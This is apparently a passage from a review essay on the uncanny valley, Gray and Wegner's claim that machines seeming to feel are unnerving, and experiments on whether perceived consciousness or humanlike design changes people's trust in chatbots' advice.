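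The average also combines two comparisons. The climb out of the valley, from near-human things to humans, had an effect of 1.34, while the fall into it had an effect of 0.64. The larger effect is weak evidence for Mori's hypothesis, because people might prefer humans to androids even if there were no valley. Only the fall, the smaller effect, distinguishes his curve from a line that keeps rising, though questions about likability may have made the fall look smaller than it is.

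Mathur, Reichling and colleagues mapped the curve in the most detail in *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020). They collected photographs of 122 real robots and 60 people, all facing the camera with neutral expressions, and made sure they had good coverage of the whole range from mechanical to human. At six universities in four countries, 358 participants rated how human each face looked and, about two weeks later, how friendly or creepy it would be to interact with. Both scales ran from −100 to +100.

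The ratings formed a clear valley. Likability reached a first peak of −18 for very mechanical faces, fell to −67 and then rose to about +60 for faces that were almost indistinguishable from human ones. The low came at −24 on the likeness scale, only about 38% of the way from machine to human. Mori had expected the drop to start much closer to a perfect likeness. His design advice also looks less attractive, because people mildly disliked the robots even at the first peak. The likability question used "creepy" as the opposite of "friendly", so we can't tell eeriness from ordinary dislike in these results.

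A smaller study, *Understanding the Uncanny*, also found a clear valley when 72 people viewed pictures of 60 robots and humans. But a valley does not always appear. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) used deep learning to generate five series of images meant to run from machine to human, and had 200 people judge each series. In one series, pleasantness never dipped in the middle. In another, it dipped, but the images did not become steadily more human. A third had only a shallow valley. The way a designer makes a robot more human evidently matters, as well as how human it becomes.

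### Trust in robot faces

Before the six-university study, Mathur and Reichling had tested whether the valley affects trust. According to Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, they took 80 robot faces from Google Images, leaving out toys and robots modeled on famous people. One group of online participants rated how human the faces looked, and another group of 342 rated how friendly or creepy the robots would be. Using separate groups made it harder for participants to guess that the researchers expected the ratings to be related. Likability followed a valley-shaped curve, even when the researchers kept only the faces that showed little emotion.

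Participants also played an investment game in which they could send any amount of their imaginary money to the robot in the picture. The experimenter would triple that amount, and the robot would decide how much to return. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* adds that players expected a real bonus if they did well. Mechanical robots received more money than moderately humanlike ones, and the most humanlike robots received the most.

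This valley in trust disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional faces. It also did not appear in two series of faces that they had edited digitally, even though likability dipped in both. Mathur concluded that trust depends more on context than likability does. Diel and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on money entrusted when they compared it with other indirect measures, but they did find a significant effect for their trust category when they grouped measures by concept.

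Oudah and colleagues later had 730 people play similar games with robots shown as images from one of their series. People generally entrusted more to robots that looked more human, but the amount dropped at the uncanny image. The researchers had picked this series for its deep valley in pleasantness, so the result shows that distrust can accompany an uncanny face but doesn't show how often it does. In both studies, people were betting on whether a robot would share its winnings. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form is relying on its accuracy instead, and a chatbot could be accurate even if it seemed eerie.

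### Why a near-human face might repel

Mismatched features are one possible cause. If a face has human skin but mechanical eyes, the skin leads people to judge it by human standards, which the eyes don't meet. Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed several explanations and found good support for this one. It fits experiments in which exaggerated facial expressions looked stranger the more realistic the face was. People accept enormous eyes on a cartoon character but would find them disturbing in a photograph.

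The later meta-analysis complicates this explanation. Swapping features between more and less realistic faces is the most direct way to create a mismatch, but it had no significant effect on average. Distorting a face's features or proportions had the largest effect of any method, at 1.46, though this result came from only four papers. Altered or partly realistic animals also produced a strong effect. Perhaps people object to a face that departs from what they expect of its kind, whether or not it mixes human and artificial parts. If so, human likeness matters mainly because people know precisely what a human face should look like.

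A second explanation, which goes back to the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch in 1906, is that people dislike things they can't classify. If this is right, the most disliked faces should be the ones people have most trouble sorting into robots and humans. Mathur and colleagues tested this by having participants click "robot" or "human" as fast as they could while software tracked the mouse. A cursor that veers toward one button before landing on the other suggests that the person was undecided. People were evenly split over faces about 71% of the way to human, but likability was lowest at 38%. They almost always recognized the most disliked faces as robots, and they did not, on average, dislike the ambiguous ones. Confusion explained very little of the link between human likeness and likability.

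*Understanding the Uncanny* reports that both atypical features and ambiguous category provoke aversion, so uncertainty may still contribute. But the 182-face study is strong evidence against uncertainty as the main cause, at least when people view still photographs knowing that some show robots. It is less informative about Mori's handshake, in which someone who had no doubt that a hand was real suddenly learns that it is artificial.

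Mori guessed that the reaction serves self-preservation, and others have developed this idea into several theories of threat avoidance. In one version, a face that looks slightly wrong triggers an ancient defense against infection, because sick people and corpses also look slightly wrong. Another version holds that people evolved to avoid unhealthy mates. Eeriness tends to go with fear and disgust, which supports these theories. One experiment also found a similar effect in macaque monkeys, whose reaction could not have come from films about androids. However, feeling disgusted by an android does not show that the disgust evolved to prevent disease. The theories also do not clearly explain why the dip comes at 38% rather than 90%. Robertson objects that Mori treats the reaction as universal, when age, religion, culture and much else probably influence it.

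These explanations all start from how a thing looks. Gray and Wegner later proposed that machines are unnerving when they seem to feel, which does not depend on appearance.

### A curve for something without a face

A text chatbot has no skin or hands that could look or feel wrong. It doesn't move either, although the pace of its replies might play a similar role. Looking for an uncanny valley among chatbots therefore requires a new measure of human likeness for the horizontal axis. *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents* offers a starting point by treating human likeness as closeness to human norms in outward appearance, behavior or inner states, of which only outward appearance requires a body.

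The simplest replacement is the share of readers who mistake a chatbot's messages for a person's. This is easy to measure, and 100% would correspond to Mori's idea of a perfect likeness. But current chatbots write so fluently that many may already be near the right-hand end, where the curve predicts high affinity. The valley would then lie among older, clumsier programs. The share could also vary with what readers know about the source. The same message could score 95% among readers who don't know where it came from and much lower among ChatGPT users, who know they are using software however human its prose is.

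Researchers could get a different ordering by rating how much a chatbot behaves like a person when it remembers earlier conversations, jokes, hesitates or changes the subject. A chatbot can be humanlike in some of these ways and not in others, so mismatch is the easiest of the appearance-based explanations to apply to text. For example, a companion chatbot might console a user tenderly about her father's death and, ten minutes later, ask whether he has any plans for the weekend. The same lapse would be a minor bug in a booking system, but from a chatbot that had sounded like a close friend, it may feel eerie in much the same way as the cold prosthetic hand in Mori's example.

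The explanation based on category uncertainty also applies to chatbots, but only when users don't know whether they are talking to a person or a machine, as in an unlabeled customer service chat. Theories about avoiding infection and unhealthy mates explain little about reactions to text. A chatbot that speaks is closer to Mori's examples, since Diel and colleagues found that distorted human voices can produce an uncanny effect on their own.

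The remaining option is to order chatbots by the inner states they describe or by those people perceive in them. These can differ, since a chatbot may write at length about its loneliness and convince nobody. Perceived mind is also a poor measure of human likeness. In *Seeing Minds in Others*, people attributed no more mind to humanoid robots than to mechanical ones, and their attributions rose only between humanoid robots and humans. Much of Mori's first hill would therefore shrink to a single point on an axis of perceived mind. Using that axis would also change the hypothesis, because a machine could then unnerve people without resembling them.

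## Gray and Wegner's account: machines that seem to feel are unnerving

Mind perception theory began as an account of who deserves protection and who deserves blame. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, extended it to explain the uncanny valley. They argued that a robot's lifelike face is unnerving because it leads people to perceive a mind that can feel. If they are right, a plain metal box should also unnerve people who believe it has feelings. Later researchers call this idea the uncanny valley of mind.

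### What people expect of a machine

Gray and Wegner infer from the robot Kismet's ratings in the 2007 mind survey that people are comfortable with machines that plan and act, but assume that machines can't feel. They also cite research suggesting that people regard feeling as more essential to human beings than agency. An essential quality is one that people think of as fixed, whatever something looks like. A robot with a lifelike face therefore confuses people, because its eyes seem to convey emotion and they believe that machines have none. Psychologists had already found that people feel uneasy in many situations that violate a deep-rooted expectation, and Gray and Wegner think this is another.

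On this account, unease depends on the gap between how much experience people see in something and how much they expect that kind of thing to have. A dog's ability to feel pain doesn't unnerve people, because they expect it. A person who seems to have no feelings should also be unnerving, because people expect other people to have them. Gray and Wegner give the examples of psychopaths and philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just like ordinary people but have no conscious experience. Unlike Mori's curve, this account has no axis of human likeness, so the word "valley" fits it only loosely.

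If both halves of mind perception theory are correct, believing that a machine can feel makes people see it as worth protecting and also makes them uneasy around it.

### The three experiments

The first experiment used Kaspar, a robot with a humanlike face developed at the University of Hertfordshire. Experimenters approached 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a 12-second video of Kaspar moving. Some saw it from the front, and others saw it from behind, where only its wiring and electrical parts were visible. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). On the same scale, they rated Kaspar's capacity for pain and fear, which measured experience, and for planning and self-control, which measured agency.

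People who saw the face felt more unease on average (1.77) than those who did not (1.32). They also credited Kaspar with more experience, but not with more agency. When Gray and Wegner used both perceptions to predict unease, only experience predicted it (standardized coefficient .42, compared with −.05 for agency). In a mediation test, which estimates whether one variable affects another through a third, perceived experience appeared to account for at least part of the face's effect on unease.

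This result leaves the direction of cause open, since people who already felt creeped out may then have imagined feelings in the robot. The second experiment therefore varied the machine's described feelings directly and showed no face. Forty-five people read about the "Delta-Cray supercomputer". One group read only that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another read that it could also plan ahead, control itself and act independently. The third read that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one with agency and 3.27 for the one with feelings.

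In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was quite normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. Unease scores were 2.88 for the man without feelings, 1.88 for the normal man and 1.98 for the man who could not plan.

The table gives the averages from all three experiments, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw or read about | Unease | Perceived experience | Perceived agency |
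|---|---|---|---|
| Robot from behind | 1.32 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Robot from the front | 1.77 | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary supercomputer | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| Supercomputer with agency | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.97 |
| Supercomputer with feelings | 3.27 | 4.53 | 1.83 |
| Normal man | 1.88 | 3.68 | 4.14 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 | 4.10 | 2.30 |
| Man without feelings | 2.88 | 1.70 | 3.50 |

Gray and Wegner conclude that "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things." They also remark that any machine people credit with experience may be unnerving, and give the example of a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions, though they did not test one. They advise programmers who want to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to focus on conveying experience rather than agency. Together, these remarks imply that emotional language helps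 a chatbot while users think it is a person but hurts it once they know it is a machine.

### How much the experiments show

The effect of Kaspar's face was statistically clear, but hardly anyone can have been very disturbed, because both averages were below 2 on a five-point scale. The "quite normal" man in the third experiment scored 1.88, higher than the 1.77 for the robot's face in the first. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but it suggests that 1.77 is close to the score people give when nothing much is wrong. The experimenters in the first study also knew which video each person was watching, so they could have unintentionally influenced the answers. In the other two experiments, they did not know who was in which group.

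The second experiment has the opposite problem, because its effect is unusually large for psychology. Which description people read accounted for 83% of the variation in their unease, and the groups had only about 15 people each. The wording may be partly responsible. The description of feelings mentioned hunger and fear, which are unpleasant, and a frightened supercomputer may be unnerving because it could suffer or lash out. No group read about a computer that felt joy. The description of feelings also raised perceived experience by 3.5 points over the ordinary computer, while the one about agency raised perceived agency by only 2.1. This imbalance may explain some of the difference in unease, but the difference is too large for that to be the only cause.

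The paper reports that the description explained 49% of the variation in unease in the third experiment, but its test statistic gives about 24%. That is still a large effect, though its true size is uncertain because each group had fewer than 15 people.

Participants in the second experiment also had no reason to doubt that the computer had feelings, because the questionnaire presented this as fact. Someone who talks to a chatbot has to decide whether to believe it, and Allen and Caviola's participants mostly didn't believe GPT-4. The supercomputer result therefore suggests how people would react if they were convinced that a machine had feelings, but it is much less informative about how they react to a machine that only talks about feelings.

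The expectation itself is the least tested part of the account, since none of the three experiments asked people what they had expected. In a small side study, 28 people rated how well words for agency and experience characterize typical computers and typical humans. Humans scored far higher on both, and the difference was about as large for agency as for experience. Gray and Wegner welcome this result because it means their findings don't simply reflect experience words being more "human" than agency words. But it fits poorly with their theory, which depends on people seeing feelings as especially foreign to machines.

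They answer that the expectation is implicit. In an unpublished follow-up, they used a test that infers mental associations from how quickly people respond. People associated "human mind" more strongly with experience than with agency, whereas people who were asked outright rated agency as more characteristic of the human mind. Their answer may be right, but this result concerns what people associate with humans, so it doesn't show that people have a strong implicit belief that machines can't feel.

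Gray and Wegner concede that perceived mind isn't the only cause of the uncanny valley, since monkeys show the effect too and presumably have no theories about which things can feel. They also accept that odd facial features, unclear categories and the avoidance of threats may contribute, and they call for tests with a wider variety of robots. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) later compared the predictions of nine kinds of theory in a single experiment. The results favored configural processing, which is how people perceive the arrangement of features as a whole. This explanation can also apply to strange-looking houses, which people don't think of as having feelings.

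### Eyes, virtual characters and job descriptions

If faces are unnerving because of the minds they suggest, the eyes should matter more than other features. Schein and Gray (2015), in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, showed 110 people a headshot of a middle-aged man, either intact or with the eyes or nose cut out. Participants rated the eyeless man the most uncanny and the least able to feel pain and fear. The noseless man did not differ significantly from the intact one on either measure, so damage to the picture alone was not enough to produce the effect.

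Perceived lack of experience accounted for about a third of the effect of removing the eyes. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps just that empty eye sockets are horrible to look at. The study also used a human face, so it supports the claim about people who seem to lack feelings rather than the claim about machines that seem to have them.

The best follow-up on machines is *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, in which Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments. Participants read short descriptions of a new generation of robots, presented as tools, as agents that could plan ahead and control themselves, or as "experiencers" that could feel. Robots with feelings were the eeriest, as Gray and Wegner would predict, but robots with agency were also eerier than tools. In the 2012 supercomputer experiment, the difference between agents and tools was tiny and not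 statistically significant, perhaps because the groups were so small. Agency may therefore add more to eeriness than Gray and Wegner thought, though less than feelings do.

Appel and colleagues' main result was the same whether the robot seemed male or female, but the effect was weaker when they introduced the robot as working in a nursing environment. In a similar earlier experiment by Waytz and Norton, cited in *Now you feel it, now you don't* (Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis, 2016), people found a robot with emotions less eerie as a social worker than as a data analyst. The expectation account can explain both results if people expect feelings in some jobs and not in others, but it would then have to drop the idea that people expect all machines to lack feelings. A simpler possibility is that a caring job makes almost any robot seem less sinister.

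Both the supercomputer and these robots existed only on paper. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 participants a virtual reality conversation between two avatars, a man and a woman, in a plaza. According to ZME Science, the avatars talked about the exhausting heat, and the woman complained about a friend who was late. Some participants believed that humans controlled the avatars, and others believed that a computer did. The researchers also varied whether the conversation was supposedly scripted or spontaneous. Eeriness was highest among people who thought the avatars were artificial intelligences acting on their own. Appearance can't explain this, because everyone saw the same scene.

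The experiment is good evidence that believing in a digital mind can unnerve people, but not that they are unnerved by its feelings in particular. Acting without a script is closer to agency than to experience. So is understanding someone else's frustration, at least according to the 2007 survey, where recognizing emotions was part of agency.

Stein and Ohler also offer a different explanation, connecting the unease to a threat to human distinctiveness, since people think of empathy and social understanding as uniquely human. If people are uneasy because a machine has violated their expectations, they should get used to it, but if they feel it threatens what makes them special, better machines could make the unease worse.

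### Children and the origin of the expectation

If machines that seem to feel are unnerving because they violate an expectation, very young children who have not yet formed that expectation should not react as adults do. Brink, Gray and Wellman tested this in *Creepiness Creeps In* with 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum in Michigan. Each child watched a video of the robot Kaspar from either the front or the back, much like the videos Gray and Wegner had used. The children said whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel happy or weird. They also answered questions about its mind, such as whether it could think, choose or feel pain. To allow for differences in how children used the scale, the researchers compared these answers with the same child's answers about Nao, a friendly-looking robot.

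Children up to the age of eight found the two views of Kaspar about equally creepy. From about nine, they found the front view creepier, and the difference grew with age. The younger children probably understood the questions. They rated Nao as less creepy than Kaspar, and in a separate check, three-year-olds picked out the creepy or weird toy from a pair 90% of the time.

This counts against the theory that people are born with a defense against faces that look diseased or dead, because such a defense should work in small children too. It doesn't refute the theory, since some inherited tendencies appear only later in childhood. But Brink and colleagues offer a plausible alternative explanation. Small children readily believe robots can think and feel, and they learn only gradually that machines are not supposed to.

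The results for perceived mind are harder to reconcile with the 2012 account. Younger children who saw more of a mind in the robot found it less creepy. The coefficient was −.55 at age four and −.23 at nine. It was no longer significant at ten, and by sixteen it was +.23, which was also far from significant. Brink and colleagues see a trend toward the positive link found in adults, although they found no significant positive link at any age. They point out that they had few older teenagers and a coarse rating scale.

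The nine-year-olds' results are especially puzzling because they already found the humanlike view creepier, but those who saw more of a mind in the robot found it less creepy. Seeing a mind in Kaspar therefore doesn't seem to be what unnerved them about its face. The study cannot show whether feelings in particular matter, because the researchers averaged experience and agency into a single score.

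If children have to learn this expectation, later generations might not acquire it. Brink and colleagues suggest that children who grow up with capable robots may find even very humanlike ones familiar and comforting, while today's adults continue to find them creepy. Schein and Gray similarly think the uncanniness would disappear if people came to accept that robots can feel. If so, the 2012 results may already be out of date for people who have spent years talking to chatbots.

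### Robots that seem eerier when they seem less capable

Quadflieg and colleagues tested the 2012 claim on more varied material, and their results did not support it. They used 40 pictures of a robot with a human in everyday situations, such as giving directions, hugging or donating money to a beggar. The pictures came from *In our own image* (2015), for which Wang and Quadflieg had replaced one of the two people in each stock photograph with the robot, Nao.

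In the first study, 155 people rated the pictures online. The robot seemed eerier when it appeared less intelligent and less capable of emotion. Gray and Wegner predict the opposite for emotion, but the link was weak and disappeared when the researchers controlled for how animate and humanlike the robot seemed. In the second study, 106 people in a laboratory rated 20 of these pictures and 20 matching ones with two humans. Perceived emotion was unrelated to how eerie the robot seemed. Usefulness predicted eeriness most strongly, with less useful robots seeming eerier.

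The less emotion people saw in the humans in the pictures, the eerier those humans seemed. This agrees with the experiment on the man without feelings, so Gray and Wegner's account has held up better for humans than for machines.

Wang and Quadflieg had earlier collected similar ratings from 26 people after a brain scan. Robots that seemed more capable of emotion were rated slightly eerier, but the average correlation of .12 was not statistically significant. The link between a robot's perceived capacity for emotion and its eeriness was therefore weakly negative in one of the three samples, absent in another and weakly positive in the third. These results are best read as showing no consistent link in these pictures, rather than a link opposite to the one Gray and Wegner proposed.

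Both teams also asked how believable each scene was, which is a rough test of whether it violated expectations. In the first study by Quadflieg and colleagues, robots that seemed more capable of emotion were less believable but no eerier. These robots seem to have violated people's expectations without making them uneasy, though the second study did not replicate the link with believability. In the brain-scan study, less believable robot scenes were eerier, with an average correlation of −.40. Violated expectations may therefore contribute to eeriness, even if a robot's apparent feelings are not what violates them. A useless robot might also seem wrong to people who think of robots as things built for a purpose.

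A defender of the 2012 account could reply in several ways. Nao is a charming robot, and it was the least creepy of the three that Brink and colleagues showed to children. People who rate a robot in a photograph as capable of emotion may only be following the story in the picture, as they might call a cartoon mouse sad. The pictures also differed in many ways. A hug suggests more emotion than giving directions, but it is also a warmer scene, and the warmth could hide any unease. The first study made this more likely by using a scale from "reassuring" to "eerie", but the second fixed the problem by asking only about eeriness.

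These replies are partly convincing, particularly the one about photographs. But people usually infer a machine's inner life from what it does, as Quadflieg and colleagues' participants did, rather than from a description they have to take as true. So far, the evidence that feelings make machines eerie comes mainly from studies in which researchers told people what kind of mind a machine had. Studies in which people judged for themselves have had mixed results.

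### Seeing a mind and then taking it back

Wang, Cheong and colleagues, psychologists at Emory University, accept that mind perception is involved in the uncanny valley but think Gray and Wegner have the process backwards. In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception* (2020), they ask why seeing a mind in something should be eerie in androids but not in pets or cartoon characters. They propose that people see a mind in an android's face at first glance, then notice that something is off and stop attributing one to it. They call this change dehumanization and think it causes the eerie feeling.

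To test this, they showed 58 students pictures of 19 humans, 25 androids and 13 mechanical-looking robots. The students saw all the faces for a tenth of a second each, then for half a second, then for a full second. Each time, they rated how alive the face looked, from 1 to 6. Ratings of the androids fell from 3.14 after a tenth of a second to 2.44 after half a second, and then barely changed. Ratings of the humans stayed at about 5 and ratings of the mechanical robots at about 1. "We found that the opposite is true," Wang said of the mind perception account in Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots*.

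Wang and colleagues' conclusion goes too far because it assumes that, if Gray and Wegner were right, an android would seem more alive the longer people looked at it. Gray and Wegner's account concerns how much feeling people see in a machine compared with what they expect, and it makes no prediction about the first half second. Even after a full second, the androids seemed much more alive than the mechanical robots (2.37 against 1.08), so people still saw some life in them. Something can also look alive without seeming able to feel, as plants do.

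In a second pair of experiments, with 22 students in each, the researchers tested whether the drop in animacy was connected to eeriness. After the first tenth of a second, they replaced each face with a filtered version that kept only the fine detail or only the coarse shapes. The androids' animacy ratings no longer fell, and their faces seemed a little less uncanny. Their uncanniness rating was 3.99 instead of 4.39 with only fine detail, and 3.83 instead of 4.07 with only coarse shapes. The filter had no significant effect on how uncanny the human and mechanical faces seemed.

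The design makes this result hard to interpret. The students rated the same faces in a normal round and a filtered round, and they seem to have done the filtered round second. At a tenth of a second, the filter had not yet come on, so the pictures in the two rounds were identical. But the androids' animacy ratings were already much lower in the filtered round (2.69 versus 3.46 in one experiment and 2.80 versus 3.52 in the other), probably because the students had learned by then which faces were artificial. So the later drop may have disappeared because the ratings started out low, and the faces may have seemed less uncanny because the students were used to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure may have distorted the uncanniness ratings.

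The Emory account is still a reasonable explanation of faces that fool people briefly. It fits Mori's story of the handshake better than Gray and Wegner's account does, because the eerie feeling in that story also depends on a discovery. A customer who realizes halfway through a chat that the sympathetic agent is a program might have a similar experience, over minutes instead of milliseconds. But the Emory account can't explain the unease about the Delta-Cray supercomputer. People who read about it knew from the start that it was a machine, and the more feeling they saw in it, the more uneasy they were.

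## Does attributing consciousness to a chatbot raise trust in it?

People can find a machine unnerving and still believe what it tells them, so whether they trust a chatbot that seems conscious is a separate question from whether it makes them uneasy. Mind perception theory is about protection and blame, and Mori's uncanny valley is about affinity. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Both theories need an extra premise to connect a perceived mind to trust in this sense.

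### From a perceived mind to trust

One possible premise is that people treat agency as a sign of competence. If a chatbot seems to reason, plan and remember well, they may conclude that it is likely to be right. On this premise, mind perception theory predicts that trust rises with perceived agency and does not depend on perceived feelings.

Another possibility is that experience signals good will. A chatbot that can feel could perhaps care about its user, and people tend to trust those who care about them. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, told participants that the same conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who perceived a caring motive rated the AI as more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. This supports the idea that perceived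 good will raises trust. But a chatbot could have feelings and still be manipulative, so seeing feelings in it should raise trust only in people who also assume that those feelings are kind.

If people distrust what repels them, the uncanny valley implies that trust should dip when a chatbot is almost humanlike. Trust in robot faces dipped this way in Mathur and Reichling's investment game, but not when they looked only at the unemotional faces. On Gray and Wegner's account, trust should fall whenever people see feelings in a machine, however humanlike it is.

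| Theory and added premise | The chatbot seems better at thinking | The chatbot seems to feel more |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception theory, if agency signals competence | Trust rises | No change |
| Mind perception theory, if experience signals good will | No change | Trust rises |
| Mori's valley, if people distrust what repels them | Depends on how humanlike the chatbot already seems | Depends on how humanlike the chatbot already seems |
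| Gray and Wegner's account, if people distrust what unnerves them | Little change | Trust falls |

The predictions conflict most over feelings. Suppose a companion chatbot starts saying it is lonely, and its users believe it. Their trust should rise if they take feelings as a sign of good will, fall if feelings in a machine unnerve them, and stay the same if they care only about competence. The effect of attributing consciousness is even harder to predict, because consciousness loaded about equally on agency and experience in the 2007 mind survey.

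### Advice on population sizes

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Colombatto and colleagues, in which the 410 US adults who rated ChatGPT's mind also answered 40 questions about the populations of countries. They received advice that they believed came from ChatGPT. It actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. The advice contradicted participants' first answers on 39% of the questions, and participants changed their answers on 58% of those.

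People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT switched slightly less often. The correlation was −.10, so perceived consciousness accounted for about 1% of the variation in switching. This correlation was barely significant (p = .043), and a rank correlation, which limits the influence of a few very high ratings, was not significant.

The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. The Bayes factor for a positive correlation against no correlation was 0.02, so the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation. For a correlation in either direction against none, it was 0.47, which is too close to 1 to strongly favor either hypothesis. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people who saw consciousness in ChatGPT were not more willing to take its advice, but weak evidence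 that they were less willing.

The researchers first planned for 200 participants, found the result inconclusive and kept recruiting until they had 500, of whom they excluded 90. Adding participants after looking at the results makes ordinary significance tests less reliable, which is another reason to rely on the Bayes factors here.

The results were clearer for perceived intelligence and perceived experience, such as happiness or guilt. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who thought it had hardly any experience, people switched about 3 percentage points more often for every 10 extra points they gave its intelligence on the 100-point scale. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more experience took its advice less often. Perceived consciousness was related to both ratings, so their opposite effects may have nearly cancelled out.

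This supports the premise that agency signals competence. It counts against the idea that experience signals good will, although good will hardly matters for factual questions such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may think of an emotional AI as volatile, biased or unpredictable. That would explain the result even if participants did not find ChatGPT eerie, but the researchers did not ask them whether they saw AI this way or whether ChatGPT unnerved them.

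The researchers also tested whether switching followed a curve as perceived consciousness rose, but a straight line fitted better. This is weak evidence for or against Mori's valley, because perceived consciousness is not the same as human likeness. Half the participants also rated consciousness at 6 or lower out of 100, so few people were in the upper part of the range.

All of these results are correlations, and people who saw consciousness in ChatGPT also used social AI, such as Replika, more often. Frequent users of social AI took ChatGPT's advice less often, while frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took it more often. After adjustment for these two kinds of use, how often people used ordinary chatbots predicted neither advice-taking nor perceived consciousness. Part of the weak negative link between perceived consciousness and switching could therefore reflect which apps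 people were used to.

Another limitation is that the advice was only about as accurate as participants' own first answers. It was right 62% of the time, and their first answers were within a percentage point of that. Their final accuracy was also about the same, so participants lost little accuracy by ignoring the advice. In everyday use, a chatbot often has far more information than the person asking, and its track record might affect trust more than beliefs about its mind. Participants also risked little by following bad advice, unlike someone asking about a drug interaction.

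### Saying you trust a chatbot and acting on its advice

The result was different when Colombatto and colleagues asked the same participants how much they trusted ChatGPT. People who attributed more consciousness to it reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of .25 and a Bayes factor of more than 43,000 in favor of a link. For trust in its advice on the country questions, the correlation was .11, and the Bayesian test was inconclusive.

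People who reported more general trust did switch to ChatGPT's advice more often (r = .41). If perceived consciousness affected switching only through general trust, its correlation with switching should be about +.10 (.25 × .41), but it was −.10. The three published correlations imply that, among people reporting equal general trust, this correlation would be about −.23. People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT therefore tended to follow its advice less than their stated trust would suggest.

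Part of this gap may come from the questions rather than from a difference between what people say and what they do. "Advice in general" includes recipes, job applications and family arguments, and someone could trust ChatGPT on those without trusting it on questions about populations. That would explain why the link between attributed consciousness and trust was weaker when the trust question was about the task itself. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which would produce a positive correlation between any two rating scales but not between a rating and a choice.

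Other research finds a similar gap between stated trust and behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported trust correlated .425 with following an AI's recommendations, almost the same as the .41 in the ChatGPT experiment, and accounted for only 18% of the variation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how they behaved when incentives were involved.

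Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about chatbots' made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on them heavily. The researchers, who interviewed students and had them think aloud, attribute this to social factors that make an AI easier to approach than a human expert. A student may use a chatbot at midnight because it is available and they don't have to worry about looking stupid. Students can rely on a chatbot for such reasons without believing that it is competent or conscious.

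General trust in chatbots may influence whether people check an answer as well as whether they accept it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. A browser extension recorded which other sites they visited. Participants who said they trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other websites. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants rated their trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced the ratings.

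### Names, voices and friendly manners

Much of the evidence that people trust humanlike machines more comes from research on design rather than on perceived consciousness. The classic example is a 2014 driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley. According to Colombatto and colleagues' description of this line of work, people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had features such as a name, a gender and a voice, even though these didn't affect how well it drove. But a name and a voice can make a car seem smarter as well as more able to feel, so we can't tell from such an experiment which impression raised trust.

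Voice has a similar effect in language models. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 interacted with a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech. People saw the system as more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate when it also spoke. The system referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Saying "I" raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk in only one of the contexts tested.

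*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,530 people, again found that speech raised perceived accuracy and that using "I" had no general effect. People aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less conscious than older people did, and they trusted it less. This fits the positive link between perceived consciousness and self-reported trust. But they also thought it was less competent, which alone could explain their lower trust.

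Using "I" is the simplest way for a chatbot to present itself as having a point of view, but it has only a weak effect and seems to matter less than whether the chatbot speaks aloud.

A cross-cultural experiment casts doubt on the idea that humanlike design generally raises trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name and emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

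Participants then played a trust game for real incentives, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Bayes factors for comparisons with the least humanlike version ranged from 12 to 35 in favor of no difference. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either. The humanlike design did lead people to rate the chatbot as more humanlike and send it more messages.

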